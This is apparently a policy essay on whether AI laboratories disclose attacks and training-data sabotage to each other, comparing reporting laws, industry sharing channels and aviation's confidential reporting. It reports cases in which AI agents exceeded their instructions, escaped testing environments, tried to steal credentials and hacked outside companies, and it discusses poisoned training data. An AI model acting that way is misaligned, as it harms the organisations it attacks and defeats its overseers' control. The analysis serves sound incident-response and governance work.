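In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) writes that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records after the one on Hugging Face, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. He thinks both are bad. Only the second would count as a cost of concealment, and the remedies differ, since a promise to share warnings doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the attack. RubyGems lost out either way. Willison writes that the agents had tried to steal credentials through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix for more than two months.

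Another case provides better evidence of deliberate silence. Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, and that the company kept this secret while it dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Other laboratories were searching their records that summer and could have used a second example of what to look for.

Even a public warning can't prevent every incident. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first statement, the British government's AI Security Institute began a test in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory exceeded their instructions. The institute had set up its test differently from Irregular's, so correcting Irregular's mistake would not have prevented this. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

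Google's long silence probably did the other three laboratories very little harm, because all three already knew about their own incidents and Irregular had closed the gap. Google had notified the companies that Gemini broke into, but not the public. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the Wall Street Journal the incidents had not seemed to warrant public disclosure, since they had done those companies no harm. The public silence was not very effective, since by early August ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had pointed out that Irregular listed Google as a customer.

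The silence made it harder for outsiders to understand what had gone wrong. Constantin argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would point to what the models can do, while one badly configured test points to a problem with managing a supplier. Announcing the incidents one at a time made the first explanation look more likely. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented yet, so anyone who took this at face value would have counted three affected laboratories instead of four.

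Other testing companies could learn little from Irregular's account either. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the account gave neither dates nor a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that it offered three incompatible explanations for one failure: a bad process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. A tester trying to avoid the same failure would not know which of these to guard against. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, had named the models in its own incidents, counted the violations and said when it detected them.

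### Where Natanz is a poor guide

The AEOI owned both Natanz and the other Iranian plants that needed to know about the attacks there. The facilities most like an AI laboratory belong mainly to its competitors, so besides the usual temptation to free-ride, a company has to consider how competitors would use the news. If it admits that somebody sabotaged a major training run, they learn that its next model will be late. So do its customers and investors, which Natanz did not have.

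Most of the companies that admitted break-ins in the summer of 2026 were under pressure to speak, so their admissions are weak evidence that rivals are open with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made admissions within about two weeks, and each one probably made the next easier. But Hugging Face had published before OpenAI did, and journalists already had the stories about Meta and Google. Only Anthropic seems to have spoken before anyone outside could have forced it to, and even it had just told several other organisations. A laboratory that discovers sabotage of its own training has no outside victim who might speak first, so it could stay silent for much longer.

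Laboratories say they want more sharing. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that in August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter on AI-powered cyberattacks. The signatories asked governments to coordinate their defences and share intelligence, but making that request is much easier than telling a competitor about a ruined training run.

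Staff also move between AI companies far more easily than an Iranian centrifuge engineer could move to another country's enrichment plant, so news of an attack can spread without an official warning. It may spread slowly, though, because employees have confidentiality agreements and often some loyalty to their old colleagues. OpenAI's whole staff knew about the 2023 breach, yet the press didn't report it for fifteen months.

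Suspicion also has different consequences when researchers can easily change employers. A researcher whom managers wrongly suspect can join a rival, which is a much milder outcome than prison in Iran, but the laboratory then loses someone who may have understood the failed run better than anyone else. A guilty researcher can also leave and attempt sabotage again at the next company.

AI laboratories can ask their suppliers for help, unlike Iran, which bought through smugglers and could not easily ask manufacturers. Laboratories also often share suppliers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top laboratories trust to test their most advanced models. Suppose a saboteur has a 5 per cent chance of getting into any one supplier. If four laboratories each use a different supplier, the chance that he reaches all four is about 1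 in 160,000. If they share one, it is 1 in 20. He reaches 0.2 laboratories on average in both cases, but with a shared supplier he reaches either all four or none.

A warning is also more useful when laboratories share a supplier. Anthropic had to make only one call to Irregular for the news to reach three competitors within days, and Irregular could warn each of them without revealing another customer's secrets. Anthropic could not have known which rivals were affected, and it didn't have to decide which of them to tell.

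But a supplier depends on its customers' goodwill, and its contracts may restrict what it can say about them. Irregular let each laboratory decide when to speak publicly. It has since said that companies need clearer ways to share information, with terms set in advance for sensitive evidence such as records of what a model did.

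## Can existing reporting channels carry news of sabotage between AI laboratories?

A laboratory that discovers sabotage can already warn its biggest American rivals in confidence, but as of late 2026 hardly any law would require it to. Most reporting rules apply when an AI model hurts people or escapes control, and a saboteur can ruin a training run without causing either.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finds in November 2026 that someone altered the software that prepares its training data. A new model has trained on subtly scrambled text for six weeks, and the laboratory has to restart the training. The saboteur hurt nobody and stole no model. The laboratory doesn't know whether he was an employee or an outsider. The software's supplier also serves other laboratories, so they may have the same problem.

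### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legal definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, but only if death or bodily injury results. The saboteur in the invented case changed the weights by corrupting the data, but he injured nobody, so this part of the definition would not cover what he did.

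The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its own developer to get round safety controls. Only the last might apply. The laboratory might have to report the scrambled data if one of its own AI agents had secretly scrambled it, but not if an intern had.

California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell short of the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law will affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so other governments may end up with a similar gap.

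New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the invented case. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's law because all three combine safety plans with incident reporting. New York amended its act to follow California's closely, so New York's act probably wouldn't cover a similar case in 2027 either. Illinois will require reports of "certain" unauthorised access to weights, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but a saboteur can scramble data before training starts without that access.

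The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a report. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents, which the act defines by their results, such as death, serious damage to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. A ruined training run is arguably harm to property, but the definition covers harm that an AI system causes, and sabotage harms the system itself. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and a cautious lawyer might report the sabotage as such a breach.

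Other laboratories might hear nothing even when a developer reports an incident to the authorities. GovAI notes that OpenAI informed the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but that EU rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

Congress could add a federal reporting duty. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would give developers seven days to report security breaches and other dangerous events to the Department of Commerce. The department would set the thresholds, so the invented case might or might not have to be reported.

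### What Washington asked for in October

In October 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body, told AI companies to report any incident with their models at once (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. That could well cover sabotaged training, but it is unclear what would happen to a laboratory that did not report an incident.

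On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during the training or testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the advice concerns "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and so breaks its operator's rules. The advice excludes actions directed by an adversary and the behaviour of deliberately backdoored models. It would therefore cover an agent that scrambled the data by itself, but not a human saboteur.

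In the first days, the laboratory may not know which of these it is dealing with. If it waits to find out before choosing where to report, other laboratories may go on using the altered software. The advice does tell developers to keep saved copies of the model and tamper-resistant logs, which they would need to work out which it was.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the three agencies, is planning guidance that fits sabotage better. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the guidance will cover incidents involving training data, models and the AI supply chain. NIST will also look at what technical evidence organisations need to share with each other.

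### Channels a laboratory can choose to use

The most suitable channel is a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, signed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists data poisoning, which means corrupting what a model learns from, as an example of a flaw. It defines threats to include unauthorised "manipulation" of models, so the invented case fits both categories.

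The laboratory could therefore warn the other members, and they could search for the same alteration that day. Under the agreement, they may use what they learn only for safety and security. That should reassure a victim that fears a rival will exploit the news, though the rival's managers will still know that a competing model will be late.

It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said members had shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The forum says this led to improvements, but it gives no numbers and doesn't mention a sabotaged training run. Sharing a jailbreak is also much less embarrassing for a laboratory than reporting sabotage, since every model is vulnerable to jailbreaks. The Future of Life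 Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear.

The government has been planning its own information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, since the summer of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The centre apparently had not opened by early November. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House had by then also left CISA out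 of the task force, even though CISA knows infrastructure operators better than any other agency.

A third group, Gold Eagle, started in July 2026, but it handles software flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) explains that AI developers, banks, utilities and government engineers use it to decide which flaws to fix first. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes these as flaws that advanced AI systems have found. Gold Eagle publishes flaws through an existing disclosure system, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. If the saboteur got in through a flaw in the supplier's software, the laboratory could report the flaw without mentioning sabotage, and the repair would protect everyone who uses the software. But if the saboteur was an employee using his own password, there would be no software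 flaw to repair.

The table applies each channel to the invented case. The Illinois deadlines come from National Law Review, and the California deadlines come from its *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Channel | Must the laboratory report? | To whom, and how fast | Would other laboratories hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, unless an AI model did it | State emergency office, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Not from the laboratory |
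| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | The state, within 72 hours | Not from the laboratory |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Probably not | The state, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Not from the laboratory |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Possibly | EU AI Office, within five days for a serious breach | No duty to tell them |
| Advice of October 2026 | No, and it excludes human saboteurs | NIST and the National Security Agency, no fixed deadline | Perhaps, if the laboratory follows the advice on sharing lessons |
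| Frontier Model Forum | No | Other members, no fixed deadline | Yes, five of them |
| AI-ISAC | Apparently not open | Undecided | Its purpose, if it opens |
| Gold Eagle | No | Federal agencies and partner companies, no fixed deadline | Only about a software flaw |

### Why the lawyers may object

A frank report of the sabotage would cover what failed, when the laboratory found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company as to someone trying to prevent the next attack. Shareholders could sue too. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and a company in that position has to consider how investors would react to a ruined training run. But staying silent is also a legal risk if the loss is large enough that the company should have told investors.

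National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay privileged and courts can't easily demand them. But privilege depends on restricting who sees the findings, so a laboratory with a legitimate reason for seeking it may still hide the cause of an incident from its own data engineers if it follows this advice too strictly.

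One remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a report against the company that made it. GovAI recommends trying this, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes it too. The IAPS paper also proposes a deposit that each developer would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back gradually if it took part in good faith. The deposit would help solve the problem of the ten facilities, which would all accept a duty to warn but stop supporting it once one of them was hit. A developer would pay before it knew whether it would be the first victim, and would lose some of the money if it stayed silent.

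Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who tell each other that their models are late could use the news to agree on prices or release dates. The Forum says it designed its agreement to comply with competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gives American companies some protection. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the act exempts them from competition law when they share threat data and keeps the data confidential when they give it to the government.

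That law covers "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures", according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. It would probably cover the altered code from the invented case but not test scores from a disappointing run. Laboratories might have to pool those scores, however, to notice a saboteur who damaged one run at each of them.

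The law lapsed in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September. Congress has since renewed it only until 11 December, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. The House has voted to extend it to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A laboratory that finds sabotage in November can't be sure that the same protection will exist when it finishes investigating.

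Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's sharing centre, said the law's first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members but made organisations less willing to share with the federal government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. If AI companies behave the same way, another lapse would hurt Gold Eagle more than it would hurt the Forum. Industry associations told Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections, though they were lobbying for an extension at the time.

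### Classified warnings and foreign laboratories

The first hint of sabotage may come from a spy agency. Suppose it intercepts a message showing that a foreign government has broken into a supplier's software. If the message is classified, the law generally bars the agency from showing it to laboratory staff who lack security clearances. Clearing one person at each laboratory wouldn't solve this, because that person couldn't legally tell the uncleared engineers what to look for.

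The agency can avoid this by passing on the method without revealing the source, for example by telling laboratories to compare the software's output with its input. Somebody has to approve that wording, which takes time. The House's defence bill would require the government to be able to share threat data in real time, but the sharing would still have to comply with protections for classified information, so the limit would remain.

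Existing channels are less likely to reach foreign laboratories. The Forum's six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American or American-owned. It plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers but has not said which ones. ByteDance, which has had a sabotage case, is not a member. An American laboratory that suspected the Chinese government of an attack would struggle to justify warning a Chinese laboratory, because the warning might reach that government.

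Governments share technical warnings abroad when they want to. After Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies, the United States and its partners shared information with 80 other countries, according to Wiley Rein. A published notice about a software flaw reaches Chinese laboratories too, without anyone having to decide whether to help them.

### What nine other industries do

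*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that few systems try both to help people learn from failures and to hold someone responsible for them. People who expect a fine will not volunteer what went wrong, so an industry may need a separate system for each purpose.

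Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and call the second kind a near miss. By that definition, the invented case is a near miss if the laboratory might have released the damaged model. But they limit their proposals to harm that AI causes and exclude attacks on AI systems by outsiders, so sabotage falls outside their scope. It also falls outside the scope of the IAEA's guide to learning from nuclear accidents.

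GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about whether developers should have to report near misses. GovAI says they should, because near misses show what will fail next. The Forum prefers voluntary sharing, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad duties would bury serious reports and discourage early warnings. The Forum also fears that companies will share less if telling each other about a problem obliges them to tell a regulator. Its members have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, since they are the companies that would have to report, but this last concern is fair. If sending a warning through the Forum started a legal deadline, the laboratory's lawyers would want to approve the warning first.

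One compromise is to require incident reports above a threshold and make them voluntary below it. Dixon and Frase (2024) favour such a mixture in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The threshold would need to depend on more than injury. For example, a law could require a report whenever somebody deliberately corrupts a large training run through software that other developers use.

Another lesson of the nine-industry study is to collect reports from several kinds of witness. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported. Air traffic staff provided 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. In AI, data suppliers and testing companies should also be able to report,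 since the supplier in the invented case may be the first to notice that someone changed its software. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want independent reporting to cover open models and AI agents too, which would extend it well beyond the few largest developers.

### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation's confidential reporting system began after one airline's safety warning didn't reach another. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't know.

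The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. Its analysts can ask the author questions before they remove his name and other identifying details. If they see a hazard, they alert the people who can fix it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

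Wei and Heim distinguish confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows who sent the report, from anonymous reporting, in which nobody does. Confidential reporting suits sabotage better because the first report will often be incomplete, and the recipient will need to ask the sender for the missing details.

The protection for pilots who report safety incidents does not cover crimes, and sabotage is a crime. A similar system for AI could still protect an engineer who unknowingly installed the altered software. That engineer may be the only person who knows when the software arrived, and someone in the same position at Natanz had strong reasons to say nothing.

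### Tens of thousands of incidents

A system that received every odd event at an AI laboratory would need to sort them quickly. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something problematic. Mills's unnamed sources counted failed attempts, and some of the testing was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the cases caused no known harm.

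Reading 30,000 incident reports at 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford that, but a state's emergency office might not have six people who understand the reports.

Laboratories would also learn the same thing from many of the incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its testing environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in a test it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 incidents, but other laboratories would need only one warning that included how often the attempts occurred.

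It would be better to sort reports first by whether the same thing could happen at another laboratory tomorrow than by damage. The invented case of altered software from a shared supplier would then go to the top, whereas sorting by damage would put it at the bottom because it hurt nobody. No sorting method helps with a sabotaged run that everyone has blamed on poor design, since nobody will have reported it.

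### A warning that names nobody

The laboratory in the invented case could warn the others in a few lines, sent through a coordinator who knows its name but does not pass it on:

> In November, we found an altered version of a widely used tool for preparing training data. It swaps words in about one document in 50. To check your copy, run 1,000 documents through it and compare the results with the originals. We are confident that the alteration was deliberate, but we don't know who made it. Please show this warning only to your data and security teams, and send questions to the coordinator. We will update or withdraw the warning within 14 days.

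The coordinator would include the tool's name and a digital fingerprint of the altered file in the warning. The warning would leave out the laboratory, its model, the length of the delay and any suspects. It would also leave out how the laboratory noticed the alteration, in case the saboteur could use this to hide better next time. The warning would not have to wait for a full investigation, which answers the Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

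The other companies could guess who the victim is. If the warning goes to the Forum's six members, each recipient knows that the victim is probably one of the other five, and a delayed model release will soon suggest which. The coordinator can make guessing harder by including suppliers and testing companies among the possible senders, but a victim that can't accept any risk of exposure will still stay silent.

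The saboteur may also see the warning. If two people at each of the five other companies receive it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent, far below the 71 per cent limit in the earlier example of nine facilities. But an investigator close to identifying an insider might reasonably ask for a few days' delay.

A warning can be worth sending even if it is probably a false alarm. Suppose five laboratories each spend $100,000 checking for the problem, and a ruined run costs $50 million. The checks cost $500,000 in total, so the warning is worth sending if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of saving one run. A dishonest laboratory could send false warnings to waste its rivals' time, which is another reason for the coordinator to know who sent each one and to ask for the altered file.

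The hardest objection to answer is that an anonymous warning protects other laboratories but lets the victim avoid questions about why it trusted the supplier and how it missed the damage for six weeks. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and checks on whether the developer has fixed the fault. A regulator could do both in confidence, but in the invented case no American law would clearly require anyone to tell the regulator.
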